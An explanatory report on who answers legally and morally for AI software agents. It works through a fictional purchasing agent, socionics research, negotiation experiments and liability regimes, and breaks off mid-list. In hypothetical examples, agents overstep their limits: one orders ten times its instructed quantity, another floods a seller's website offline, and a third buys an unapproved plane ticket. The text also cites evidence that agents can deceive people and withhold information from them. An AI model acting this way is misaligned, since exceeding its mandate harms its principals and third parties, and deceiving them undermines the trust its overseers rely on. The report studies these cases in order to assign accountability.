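# Holding people to account for software agents: responsibility, access rules and liability in hybrid human-agent systems

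## The people and companies behind a software agent

A software agent is a program that pursues a task by choosing its own steps and acting on outside systems, such as websites, databases and payment services. Companies sell agents that file expenses, write code, deal with customers and shop. Many agents work in open systems, such as online marketplaces, which agents built and owned by unrelated parties can join. Agents that meet there can cause losses that nobody intended. A program owns nothing and no court can order it to pay, so a person or an organisation has to answer for the loss. Finding the right one depends on knowing who is behind the agent and what each of them could see and change.

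### How an agent differs from an ordinary program

Suppose a programmer writes a purchasing program that orders 20 more chairs from the usual supplier whenever fewer than five remain in stock. Anyone who reads the code can predict what it will order. A software agent instead receives a goal and decides how to reach it as it works. It plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts the plan, repeating these steps until it finishes or needs a person's input.

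Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks Claude, the company's AI model, to submit the receipts from a business trip. The agent transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and vendor, categorises the expense and files it in the employer's system. If that system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent has no script to follow. It might ask permission to fetch the expense policy from a shared drive, then continue based on what it finds.

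Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* (December 2024) uses "agent" for a system in which a language model directs the process, and "workflow" for one in which code written beforehand fixes the steps, even if a language model carries out each of them. The boundary is not sharp, and there is no agreed definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) set a practical threshold by requiring that a system be able to use its tools at least three times on its own without step-by-step instructions, and to alter things on a computer as well as read them. The index documented 30 widely used products that met these and some further criteria at the end of 2025. Seven of the 30 advertised tasks such as filling in forms, ordering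 and booking.

"Choose" here is shorthand for a computation and implies no intention or awareness. Whether a program chooses in this sense still matters when something goes wrong. If the ordinary purchasing program orders too many chairs, an investigator can find the faulty line of code and the programmer who wrote it, but there may be no such line or programmer to find when an agent makes the same mistake.

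### The chair purchase

In a fictional case, a design firm tells its purchasing agent to buy 20 chairs for at most €3,000 in an online marketplace. The agent orders 200 chairs for €28,000. While comparing offers, it also sends so many automated enquiries to a small seller's website that the site goes offline and the seller loses €40,000 in sales. The price of €140 per chair is below the €150 that the budget implied, but the agent orders too many chairs and exceeds the budget by €25,000.

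The design firm is the agent's user, the person or organisation that gives an agent its task and on whose behalf it acts. Lawyers call someone in that position the principal. The operator is the company that runs the agent as a service for users, and the developer is the company that built the model or software on which the agent runs. A host is anyone who runs a marketplace, website or platform that agents enter. The small seller is a host, because the agent entered its website, and also a third party, someone harmed by an agent without having dealt with its user. The supplier that accepted the order for 200 chairs is not a third party, because it dealt with the firm, though only through the agent.

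A firm that sends a human buyer to market has somebody it can question afterwards, and whom others can sue. With a software agent that person is missing, and companies that never meet the supplier have shaped the purchase instead. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) makes this point about the developer, which sets the scope and the safeguards of an agent that acts for somebody else. What the parties know and can change differs a good deal:

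| Party | Typically knows | Can typically change |
|---|---|---|
| User | What it wants, what it can afford and what it told the agent | The instruction, the accounts and spending power it hands over, and some approval settings |
| Operator | How it configured the agent, and often what the agent did | Standing instructions, available tools, limits and approval steps |
| Developer | How the model behaves in tests, but little about any one purchase | The model's training and built-in safeguards |
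| Host | The visits and orders that reach its own site, but often not whose agent sent them | Entry conditions, order limits and blocking |
| Third party | Its own loss and the traces in its own records | Very little, apart from its own defences |

One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI both built the model behind ChatGPT Agent and runs the service, so it controls most of the parts and can see how people use them. By contrast, businesses use HubSpot's Breeze to assemble their own agents from templates, and those agents run on OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues conclude that neither HubSpot nor its customer fully controls or sees what the other contributes, because HubSpot cannot foresee every use and the customer cannot inspect the model. Hosts are in a still weaker position, since for 21 of the 30 products the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default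 that the visitor is an AI system. They worked from public information and correspondence with developers, so some products may do better than their documentation suggests. Even an agent that discloses that it is an AI system may not reveal whom it acts for.

Often, several parties could have prevented the same loss. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in December 2023, gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable. The company that deployed the agent could have blocked purchases without explicit approval, the user could have chosen not to let the agent make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's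 consent. Each of them can therefore blame the others. The same is true of the order for 200 chairs, so asking who could have stopped it won't single out one party.

These labels vary across the literature. Shavit and colleagues would call the operator in the chair purchase a "system deployer", whereas IMDA uses "deployer" for the organisation that puts an agent to work, here the design firm. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, call the user an "operator" when the user stays in charge of every step, and they allow one agent to be the user of another. Treating an agent as a user suits engineering but not accountability, because if the firm's agent engages a second agent to compare prices, someone looking for an answerable party has to follow the chain back to a person or a company.

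### Four meanings of "responsible"

People who disagree about who is responsible for the 200 chairs may simply be using the word "responsible" in different senses. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) sort these senses in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* with the help of a scheme by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Much of what follows draws on their conditions.

Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility, requiring only that a party be one cause among several. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether the party's contribution was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The firm's instruction meets this test, although nobody at the firm wanted 200 chairs. The operator's decision to let the agent place orders of that size also meets it, as does the agent's own behaviour. Being a cause does not amount to being at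 fault, but people easily confuse the two. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England guidance advises people investigating patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" altogether because of its association with blame.

A party is morally responsible for an outcome only if it was a cause of it, could have acted otherwise, and could have foreseen the consequences. It is to blame only if it also failed in a duty or took less care than others are entitled to expect. An employee of the design firm who set a clear limit and had no reason to expect a flood of enquiries is probably not to blame for the small seller's outage. An engineer at the operator who had seen the agent overload other websites and did not fix the fault probably is to blame. On this account, the agent cannot be to blame because it cannot choose to act differently.

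Accountability is the duty to explain an action to someone entitled to ask, and to bear the consequences. It always runs towards somebody. If the marketplace's rules make users accountable for their agents, the marketplace may demand an explanation from the design firm and suspend its account, and the firm cannot escape by showing that it took every reasonable care. (Porter and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for being a proper target of blame.)

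Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty. The chair purchase raises two questions: whether the firm owes the supplier €28,000 under a contract, and whether anybody owes €40,000 for the outage to the small seller, which has no contract with the firm. Neither answer follows directly from who is morally responsible. Under strict liability, a party pays without any proof of fault. Under vicarious liability, it pays for the wrongful act of someone acting on its behalf, as an employer does for an employee. Porter and colleagues list causation among the necessary conditions of liability. This is right for negligence, but, as *What's my role?* (2024) points out, a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally at all. An agent cannot currently be liable itself, because no legal system treats AI systems as legal persons.

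### Two senses of binding an agent to its user

When engineers speak of binding an agent to its user, they mean making the agent do what the user wants, whereas lawyers and marketplace designers mean holding the user accountable for what the agent does.

Anthropic counts getting agents to pursue the right goals, in the way users would want, among the harder unsolved problems in building them. The company trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. It reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, which is encouraging, although this figure doesn't measure whether Claude checks in at the right moments. Part of the difficulty is that instructions can't cover everything. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, a study of liability that treats the user as principal,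 Gabison and Xian (2025) observe that it is impractical to anticipate every situation when writing one. The design firm specified a number of chairs and a budget, and the order for 200 chairs plainly broke both. The firm set no limit on how many enquiries the agent could send to a website, so the agent took the small seller offline without breaking any instruction.

IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Wang and Liu (2026) argue similarly in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* that an agent on a software team may carry out a change but has no authority to accept the remaining risk on that basis. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person, company or other legal entity to be accountable for every direct harm by an agent that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has an incentive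 to prevent it.

Either kind of binding can fail while the other holds. In the chair purchase, the agent did not do what the firm wanted. If the marketplace knows whose agent it was, and the firm explains the order and settles with everyone who has a claim, the engineer's binding has failed but the lawyer's has held. If the agent instead buys exactly 20 chairs within the budget but still knocks the small seller's site offline, and the seller's records contain only anonymous traffic, the firm has what it asked for, but the seller has lost €40,000 and has nobody to ask about it. In a worse case, a rival tells its own agent to flood the small seller's site, and the agent obeys perfectly.

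Even if an agent follows instructions more closely, rules are still needed about who is responsible for its mistakes. These rules do not prevent mistakes by themselves, but a firm that expects to pay for its agent's mistakes has a reason to choose a reliable agent and monitor it.

### The order of the steps

An open market full of agents is a hybrid system, one whose behaviour arises from people and software agents acting on one another under shared rules. Whether that is the right way to look at it is a preliminary question, because if better programming alone could keep such a market in order, most of the steps below would be unnecessary. After that, anyone who designs or judges the arrangements has eight questions to settle, roughly in this order:

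1. Who answers for the agent: the user, the operator, the developer or some combination of them?
2. Can the user, if the user is to answer, actually see, limit and stop what the agent does?
3. Which agents may enter the marketplace, and on what conditions?
4. How can an agent prove for whom it acts and with what authority, for instance with a delegation credential, a verifiable record of who authorised it to do what and until when?
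5. Which duties apply once the agent is inside, and what records would allow someone to trace the enquiries that took down the small seller's site?
6. Does the agent's agreement bind its user, so that the design firm must pay for 200 chairs?
7. Who owes the small seller compensation for its €40,000?
8. Will the party that owes the money be able to pay it?

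## The case for treating open agent systems as hybrids of people and software

Suppose that the developer finds and corrects whatever made the purchasing agent order 200 chairs instead of 20. The marketplace still contains many other agents, which other companies built and which work for other users, and nobody is in a position to correct all of them. People who treat an open agent system as a hybrid go further and argue that even faultless programs would not be enough to keep the market in order. Their argument runs as follows:

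1. Agents in an open system represent different users, whose interests often conflict. The design firm wants to pay little for its chairs and the supplier wants to charge a lot, so there is no common goal that a programmer could give to both of their agents.
2. The goals, permissions and rules come from people. The firm sets the budget, the operator decides whether the agent may order without approval, and the marketplace writes the terms of sale.
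3. What the agents do changes people's rights and money. The order may leave the firm owing €28,000.
4. A specification of the software alone therefore omits much of what makes the system work or fail.

The marketplace's terms and contract law determine whether the order for 200 chairs is a binding purchase or a mistake that the firm may cancel. Even an engineer who knew every line of code in the market could not tell which it is from the code alone.

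The claim about rights and money is the easiest to confirm. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, with no human approving any sale. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The employees then handed over the goods, and one received the same model of snowboard he already owned.

It is less obvious how much users' instructions matter. Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions* (2026), asked people to write instructions for agents that would haggle over a used Toyota. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer would pay a dealer $22,000, so the agents were dividing $4,000. Everyone had the same goal, since a larger share earned the writer a larger bonus. Even so, the results varied at least as much as when people haggled themselves. The text of the instructions accounted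 for about 63% of the variation and the writers' personal characteristics for about 17%, although the agents had no information about the writers.

Anthropic found almost the reverse. Employees who had asked for tough haggling got no statistically significant advantage over the others, whereas a stronger model sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than a weaker one. These findings conflict less than they seem to. The tough sellers did get about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. So the price in an instruction mattered much more than its tone, and a person had chosen both. People also decide which acts to reserve for themselves. In the experiment that *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) describes, AI agents could write and edit advertisements and choose the pictures, but only the human team members could submit the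 result.

### Socionics and the three criteria of agency

The hybrid view is older than language models. Its main source is socionics, a German research programme that brought sociologists and computer scientists together to study societies of software agents. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer (2007), in *Socionics*, compare the idea to bionics, in which engineers copy nature. The German national research foundation set up the programme in 1998 with six years of funding, and admitted only projects run jointly by a sociologist and a computer scientist. More than twenty pairs applied and six were accepted. Some projects used sociology to build better software and others used software to test sociological theories, but one, INKA, studied groups in which people and agents deal with one another directly.

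Schulz-Schaeffer (2000), in *Enrolling software agents in human organizations*, gives the reasoning behind INKA. He observes that large organisations rarely have consistent goals. In the hospital the project studied, each department had its own database and its own habits, and staff copied patient data onto paper forms and sent them through a pneumatic tube. A central computer system would either force the departments to work the same way or inherit their inconsistencies. Schulz-Schaeffer proposes instead to give each department or professional an agent that represents its interests and let the agents negotiate, so that each agent can be consistent even though the hospital is not. The argument is stronger for an open market, where the participants do not even share an employer.

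Does it make sense to say that such an agent acts? Schulz-Schaeffer takes three criteria from the sociological literature:

- **Making a difference.** An entity acts if it causes an event that changes the state of affairs. This is a low bar, which even an automatic door-closer clears.
- **Being able to act otherwise.** The entity could have done something else at the time.
- **Being able to explain.** People expect a competent actor to give reasons for most of what it does, if they ask.

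The purchasing agent made a difference. It could have acted otherwise only in the sense that it selected one order from many possible ones, which falls short of the freedom that Porter and colleagues require for blame. An agent built on a language model can also explain its actions on request, but the reasons it gives may not match the computation that led to the order. Schulz-Schaeffer notes that much of what people do also meets only the lowest criterion, and he concludes that both humans and machines have agency in degrees. This is a reasonable way to describe how a system behaves, but it doesn't settle who should pay.

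Schulz-Schaeffer also offers more practical advice on the trade-off between autonomy and control. Agents need some freedom to deal with situations their designers failed to foresee, but with that freedom they may do things their users never wanted. Organisations face the same problem with their staff and handle it by limiting each person's duties, procedures and resources. He therefore advises designers to begin where human roles are already restricted and to widen the agents' tasks gradually. In the hospital, agents would first confirm appointments and convert data between formats, and only later help to plan medication or surgery.

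The design firm could follow this advice by giving its agent the limits it would give a junior purchasing clerk, such as a €3,000 ceiling and a list of approved suppliers. Schulz-Schaeffer gave this advice because agents in 2000 were far less capable than people and could cope only in simple surroundings. Current agents can cope with much more, so the better reason today is that a restricted role usually comes with a spending limit, a supervisor and written records, all of which help to hold someone accountable.

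### The hospital shift experiment

Schulz-Schaeffer's paper set out a plan but reported no results. Meister, Schröter and colleagues (2007) reported them in *Construction and Evaluation of Social Agents in Hybrid Settings*, after testing the INKA agents on shift swapping, which hospital employees do every day. Employees swap shifts because official rosters take little account of what they want to do in their free time. They learn what to expect of one another, for example that a colleague with a family will be hard to bargain with. The researchers reduced these expectations to six "social types", each with its own preferences and willingness to compromise, and programmed agents to behave accordingly. An agent picked the shift it most needed to lose, chose a partner based partly on past dealings, and exchanged offers. As a negotiation went on, the agent would accept worse swaps but would also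 break off more readily.

Hospital employees volunteered to negotiate in the same system, each playing one of the six types. Everyone used the same computer interface, and nobody knew whether a given partner was a person or a program. The researchers scored each group on a scale from 0 to 10 with the formula

overall score = 0.8 × satisfaction + 0.2 × (10 − frustration).

Satisfaction is the average share of desired free time that the participants obtained, and frustration is the average share of their negotiations that ended without a deal, both on a scale from 0 to 10. If participants got 80% of the free time they wanted and half of their negotiations failed, the group would score 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. The mean scores were:

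| Composition of the group | Agents only | Mixed | Humans only |
|---|---|---|---|
| One social type throughout | 5.22 | 7.20 | 8.53 |
| All six social types | 7.54 | 8.27 | 8.20 |
| All settings, including others not shown | 6.59 | 7.94 | 8.37 |

Meister and colleagues had expected the mixed groups to do best, reasoning that differences between negotiators would create more opportunities to trade. They call the humans' lead "irritating" and suggest that it arose because the volunteers interpreted their roles flexibly, tried out tactics such as waiting for a good offer, and learned from one round to the next. The agents could do none of this because they followed fixed rules.

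The ranking is fragile. There were few all-human runs, and these happened to involve social types that negotiated well. The researchers slowed the agents down so that their speed would not give them away, which removed one of the agents' main advantages. Some volunteers strayed from their assigned roles, and repeated runs of the same setting produced different scores. When groups included all six types, mixed groups scored slightly higher than all-human groups. The overall means also show no special benefit from mixing, since the mixed groups' mean fell between the other two, as expected if each human simply added a better negotiator.

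The experiment gives some support to a narrower claim, that the same bargaining rules can produce different collective results depending on who takes part. It provides no evidence about accountability, because the swaps were a role play and nobody had to answer for a bad swap.

### Newer experiments with language models

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately knew what the chips were worth to them, and on each turn one player proposed a swap that the other two could accept or decline. When agents built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash played only against each other, they outperformed human traders.

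The researchers then gave people access to the same model in three forms. An "advisor" suggested a move before the player decided, a "coach" commented on the player's own proposal, and a "delegate" acted on the player's behalf. Players could also ignore the help and move by themselves. They liked the advisor best (44%, against 19% for the delegate), but the groups' total gains rose significantly only when they had access to the delegate. With the advisor and the coach, people often altered or ignored good proposals and returned to their usual ways of trading. The delegate's proposals also raised gains by 21.6% for players who were not using it.

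INKA and the chip game therefore do not show whether people or agents trade better in general, which is unsurprising given that nearly two decades of development separate the programs. The comparison within the chip game is more useful for the hybrid argument, because the result changed when the researchers kept the same model but changed who had the final say. No one could have predicted that change from a description of the model. Zhu and colleagues caution that they studied one stylised game and that other kinds of bargaining may turn out differently.

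Rules alone do not determine a market's outcome either. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) compares simulated markets of language-model agents with an earlier experiment in which people traded under the same set-up. About 50% to 60% of the human sellers took part, and their markets were not very concentrated. Participation among the agents was generally higher, often close to 100%, but trade was much more concentrated. If a host admits agents to a marketplace designed for people, the market may therefore change even if the rules stay the same.

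### Norms as part of the system

If both the programs and the rules shape the outcome, a designer needs a way to describe them together. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) describes a sociotechnical system as consisting of principals (people and organisations), the agents that may represent them, and the technical infrastructure they use. Norms specify what one party may, must or must not do in relation to another. In the chair marketplace, a supplier might commit to the buyer to deliver within ten days, the marketplace might prohibit users from letting their agents overload a seller's site, and a buyer might authorise its operator to place orders up to €3,000. Some norms can be built into the software so that nobody can break them, while others leave participants to choose whether to comply.

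Chopra and Singh also distinguish norms from outcomes. In one of their examples, the manufacturer of a driverless car listens to passengers' conversations to target advertisements. This may break no written rule, but it conflicts with the privacy that the rules were meant to protect. The small seller's outage could be a similar case if no rule limited automated enquiries.

In their scheme, three activities matter after such an event. The first is design, where the question is whether the rules reflected the needs of everyone affected by the system, including the small seller. The second is enactment, or whether the parties followed the rules. The third is adaptation, in which the participants use what happened to revise the rules. A search for a bug in the purchasing agent would cover only part of this. The scheme is a conceptual proposal, and Chopra and Singh do not test whether systems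 designed with it have fewer failures. It also depends on someone having the authority to revise the rules, which is easier to arrange in one marketplace than across the open web.

### Whether agents are only tools

A sceptic may reply that this is just an elaborate description of a tool. A lorry also operates under traffic law, carries goods for its owner and can damage a stranger's shopfront, and nobody needs a theory of hybrids to make the haulier pay. On this view, the purchasing agent is the design firm's tool, the firm answers for it, and talk of shared agency only obscures the firm's responsibility.

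Schulz-Schaeffer argues that people who think of technology as a tool expect it to stay under its user's control and to produce predictable, repeatable effects. He considers this view too narrow even for older technology. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who attributed accidents in power plants and chemical factories more to the way people and equipment were connected than to any single worker's error or machine's defect.

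The sceptic is right that calling the agent a tool helps hold people to account, because it keeps attention on those who chose it and set it to work. The hybrid view is compatible with this. For one company that runs one program on its own premises, the word "hybrid" adds little.

The tool view runs into difficulty when many tools interact. Imagine that 500 purchasing agents, each working for a different firm, each send 20 enquiries to the small seller's site within the same minute. Each agent does what its user wants, and 20 enquiries would do no harm, but 10,000 take the site offline. No firm could have prevented this by buying a better agent. Someone has to set a limit that applies to all the agents, and someone has to decide how to divide the loss. Malsch (2000) argues more generally in *Naming the Unnamable* that even if every agent strictly followed its owner's orders, nobody could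 command the society of agents as a whole, just as nobody commands a human society, even though it consists only of people's actions. This may overstate the lack of control in a marketplace, whose host can at least block agents and change the terms. But the host exercises that control through rules that apply to everybody, which an account of each tool by itself leaves out.

### Whether the hybrid view lets people escape blame

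A more serious worry is that if the whole system caused a loss, everyone in it can blame the system. Some work on hybrids, such as Kropp and Renner's *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), can be read as supporting that excuse. They discuss a boy with compulsive handwashing who wears a wristband that senses stress and prompts him to use what he learned in therapy. What happens to him depends on his therapists, his family, the engineers, the sensor data and the wristband's software, and none of the people involved understands or controls all of it. Kropp and Renner conclude that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors" and must be understood as arising within the network.

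If that claim held without qualification, the small seller would have nobody to ask for €40,000. But Kropp and Renner make several concessions that weaken it. They call attributing responsibility indispensable, because without it there could be no trust and no way to identify culpable conduct. They note that certain people, never the AI itself, authorise the introduction of an AI system. They also acknowledge the danger that each participant in a network will assume somebody else is taking responsibility. In response, they propose seven guidelines, such as keeping designs open to revision and checking for unintended consequences, but they leave open how to organise responsibility in a particular case.

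The problem comes from confusing causal responsibility with accountability. Even if many parties contributed to the outage, a rule can still make one of them answer for it, as vicarious liability already does.

Chopra and Singh show how this could work with software. In an example they adapt from other writers, a lender's algorithm rejects creditworthy Black applicants even though it uses no racial criterion. A regulator calls the lender to account and finds that it was not negligent and could not have foreseen the result. The lender escapes blame, but it still had to explain itself, and if the regulator tightens the rules, the lender must change the algorithm or risk breaking them. The regulator can question the lender throughout, even though the algorithm is opaque.

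The hybrid view is therefore compatible with firm accountability, but it does not supply it. Somebody has to write the rule that names the answerable party, and where nobody does, the worry about blame is justified. Early researchers on agent societies saw the need. Malsch and Schulz-Schaeffer list, among the proposals for keeping open electronic marketplaces safe, a requirement to trace every agent back to a person or company that bears full responsibility for its actions. Such a rule would also have to cover the agents that Malsch foresaw, which represent no user and merely keep the agent network running. The host is the obvious candidate to answer for those. (The legal scholars Beckers and Teubner use "hybrid" more narrowly, for a legal category of close human-machine association.)

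### A test for hybrid systems

Four questions, which follow the steps of the argument, are enough to decide whether a given system is hybrid:

1. Do the agents act for different users, who may want different things?
2. Do people set the goals and rules under which the agents act, and can they change them?
3. Do the agents' acts change what anyone owns, owes or is allowed to do?
4. Could the results change substantially if the people or the rules changed while every program stayed the same?

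If all four answers are yes, the designer has to specify the people and the rules along with the software. The agents must affect what happens, but they don't need to have intentions or explain themselves. One company's fleet of warehouse robots fails the first question, so the company can treat it as a complicated tool. A simulated market with invented buyers fails the third, because nobody gains or loses anything in it.

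For the chair marketplace, the answer to all four questions is yes. Its agents work for buyers and sellers with opposed interests, under budgets and terms of sale that people wrote, and their orders create debts. On the last question, if the marketplace had held every order above €5,000 until an employee of the buyer confirmed it, the same agent with the same fault would probably not have bought 200 chairs. That rule would not have helped the small seller, because enquiries, not orders, brought down its site. Anyone who applies the test should therefore define the system broadly enough to include people whom the agents can harm without trading with them.

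## Deciding who answers for an agent

Anyone writing a rule to assign responsibility for the small seller's outage must first choose who will bear it. Legal writers have proposed four main candidates: the user as the owner of a tool, the user as a kind of employer, the developer, and the agent itself. The choice matters most when nobody was careless, because ordinary negligence law may hold a careless party liable whichever candidate the rule names.

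### The user as the owner of a tool

If an agent is only a tool, the simplest rule is to make its user strictly liable for the damage it does. The small seller would only have to show that the firm's agent took the seller's site offline. It would not need to explain how a language model works or find a firm employee who made a mistake.

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, accepts the tool view for the machines of his day, because people had designed how those machines made decisions and could override them. He notes that nobody in lawsuits over surgical robots claimed that the robot itself was liable. But he expected agency law to come under strain once machines acted on information they had gathered themselves, in situations their makers had not anticipated, much as the purchasing agent does.

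*Just Strict Liability* gives a reason for strict liability that does not depend on calling the agent a tool. Someone who drives a car with driver assistance keeps control and can still take care, so a court can ask whether the driver was careless. Someone who sends out a driverless car has given up the chance to take care, so the article favours strict liability even where the technology is efficient and carries little risk. By this reasoning, a firm whose employee approves every order has only assisted its human buyer, but the design firm has replaced its buyer and should pay without proof of fault.

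But causing a loss is not always wrong. Suppose the agent had bought exactly 20 chairs, the last ones at that price, and a café had to pay €1,000 more elsewhere. The agent caused the café's loss, but only through ordinary competition. Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, object that strict liability would make the user pay for such financial losses whether or not the algorithm had done anything unlawful. They add that strict liability traditionally compensates little beyond injury and damaged property. The small seller lost only sales, so strict liability could leave it uncompensated.

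### The user as an employer

Vicarious liability is narrower because it covers only a breach of duty in the course of the job, so the café would have no claim. The small seller would have a claim if a human buyer would have committed a legal wrong by flooding its site on the firm's behalf. The advantage of this approach is that a firm cannot lower the standard of care it owes to others by replacing an employee with software.

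Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, bases the comparison on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable if its agent commits a wrong within the authority it was given, or if the principal was negligent in selecting, training or supervising the agent. Kolt uses these rules to guide the design of new ones, without arguing that they already apply to software. One obstacle to applying them directly is that both sides must consent to an agency relationship, and Gabison and Xian point out that current AI agents cannot genuinely consent.

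The comparison also weakens when an agent departs from its instructions. Vladeck recalls the legal idea of a "frolic and detour", in which an agent who defies the principal and goes off on his own business stops being an agent. If the purchasing agent did this when it ignored the limit of 20 chairs, the employer rule would not apply in exactly the cases where people want it.

In ordinary agency law, a principal with less control over an agent is less likely to be liable for its actions. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that the operators of AI programs could then escape liability by failing to control them. Users also cannot motivate an AI agent with a bonus or the threat of dismissal, as they could an employee. Kolt notes that the problem with human agents is often motivation, whereas with AI agents it is often competence. Vicarious liability for software therefore has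 to work entirely by influencing the people who choose the agent and set it up.

Kolt suggests allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm beforehand and its resources to put the harm right afterwards. A court would look at who had access to safety tests, who could alter the agent's design or operation, and who had the money and technical skill to act. For the outage, this points towards the operator, which could have capped enquiries per minute. The design firm probably did not know how many its agent was sending. The test is sensible, but it requires evidence that an outsider like the small seller rarely has, and the parties may not learn who is liable until the end of a lawsuit.

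Other writers expect engineering to close some of these gaps. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) use agency law to identify the likely problems and then ask how computer science can solve them. But according to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientists have paid too little attention to an agent's loyalty and to the third parties it deals with, although both are central to the law of agency.

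### The developer as the source of the risk

Users cannot inspect or retrain a model, so they may be unable to tell that an agent is defective, or to change it even after finding out. Gabison and Xian set out the economic argument that follows from this, which is that liability should fall on whoever can avoid the accident most cheaply. American product liability law already lets an injured person sue anyone in a product's supply chain over a faulty design, a manufacturing fault or an inadequate warning.

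In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, developers of general-purpose AI received the highest responsibility ratings. One respondent reasoned that developers decide a model's structure and default settings. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored highly, with medians of 4 to 5 out of 5 for most risks, while the people affected scored only 2 to 3. The survey asked who is responsible for addressing each risk and defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, capability and causal influence. Its results therefore support a duty on developers to prevent harm more directly than a duty to pay for it.

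Developers reply that they cannot foresee what users will do with an agent, and so cannot price the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users divide the risk by contract, once legislators and courts have clarified who is liable by default. This could work between the design firm and its software suppliers, but the small seller is not a party to their contracts.

Product liability also requires a defect, and an agent that makes one bad choice among thousands of good ones may have no obvious defect. Gabison and Xian add that more autonomous agents resemble services, for which courts usually ask whether the provider took reasonable care. Agency law would suggest a higher standard for specialised agents, but Kolt fears that large developers would then stop building them and leave the work to companies with less money and less safe products.

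### The agent as a legal person

The remaining candidate is the agent itself. Banteka (2021), in *Artificially Intelligent Persons*, reports that many scholars want to make AI a legal person so that it can be held liable for the harm it directly causes. A company is already a legal person, and can own property, sign contracts and pay damages although it has no body or mind.

In the classic discussion, *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, Solum (1992) asks whether an AI could serve as a trustee, someone who manages property for another person's benefit. He imagines this happening in stages. At first, a program helps a human trustee invest and pay the beneficiaries. As the program begins to outperform people, those who set up trusts tell the trustee to follow its investment advice, and the human does little more than sign documents. Finally, someone setting up a trust appoints the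 program alone to save a human trustee's fee.

One objection is that the program could not compensate anybody if it mismanaged the trust. Solum answers that it could buy insurance, perhaps more cheaply than a human trustee could. He concedes that insurance may not cover intentional wrongdoing and that nobody can jail a program. He argues that this hardly matters if punishment exists to deter, because the program he imagines is incapable of stealing. Kolt cites later evidence that AI agents can deceive people and withhold information from them, which weakens this argument. Solum also doubts that deterrence is the only purpose of punishment, and finds it hard to say what it would mean for a program to deserve punishment.

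Solum also considers whether a program could exercise judgment. He imagines a trust whose terms require investment in Imperial Russian bonds. A sensible trustee would stop buying them after the revolution, but a program might continue because the prices were low. In 1992, Solum thought programs were some way from handling such surprises. Current models handle many of them, which makes the objection about judgment much weaker but doesn't do the same for the one about compensation.

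Samir Chopra and Laurence White also argue for legal personhood in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), where Chopra and White ask, among other things, whom an agent serves and who must take responsibility for its actions. In a later essay, Chopra (2013), in *Personhood for Non-Humans (including Artificial Agents)*, separates two kinds of personhood. The law might treat agents as persons soon, for convenience, and leave full moral personhood and responsibility until they have more sophisticated capacities. (This is not the Chopra who wrote with Singh on sociotechnical systems.)

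Even under the convenient version of personhood, which gives the small seller a defendant to sue, the law would still have to decide who funds the agent. If the design firm could give its agent a fund of €5,000 and tell everyone else to sue the agent, the firm would cap its own losses at the expense of the supplier and the small seller. Oliver adds that an agent built to protect its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for somebody else.

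### Beckers and Teubner's three regimes

Beckers and Teubner think it is a mistake to choose one legal category, whether tool, employee or person, for all algorithms, because each suits only some situations. They also reject separate rules for each type of machine, such as lawnmowers, surgical robots and kitchen appliances. Such rules would keep multiplying, and legislators would tend to write them for whichever machines were politically controversial at the time.

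Their alternative starts from a typology in computer science that distinguishes individual, hybrid and collective machine behaviour. They link each type to what they call a socio-digital institution, a settled set of expectations about how algorithms behave in a particular social setting. The extra step is needed because technology alone does not fix an algorithm's role. A model that corrects a buyer's spelling is an instrument, but the same model represents the buyer once it has authority to place orders. Each institution brings its own risk, and the risk determines who should answer:

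| Machine behaviour | Institution | Risk | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: one algorithm acts | Digital assistance, in which someone delegates a task to an algorithm | The algorithm makes a decision that the person delegating cannot control | Whoever delegated the task |
| Hybrid: people and algorithms act together | A human-machine association | A joint decision that nobody can trace to any one member | The companies and people behind the association, usually the producer first |
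| Collective: many algorithms affect one another | Interconnectivity, without human involvement | Harm from an opaque network that nobody controls | The industry, through a fund |

The regimes apply in that order, so a fund pays only if neither of the others fits. For individual behaviour, Beckers and Teubner propose a form of vicarious liability that they call principal-agent liability. It has five conditions:

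1. A person or organisation delegates a task to an algorithm.
2. The task requires the algorithm to make autonomous decisions.
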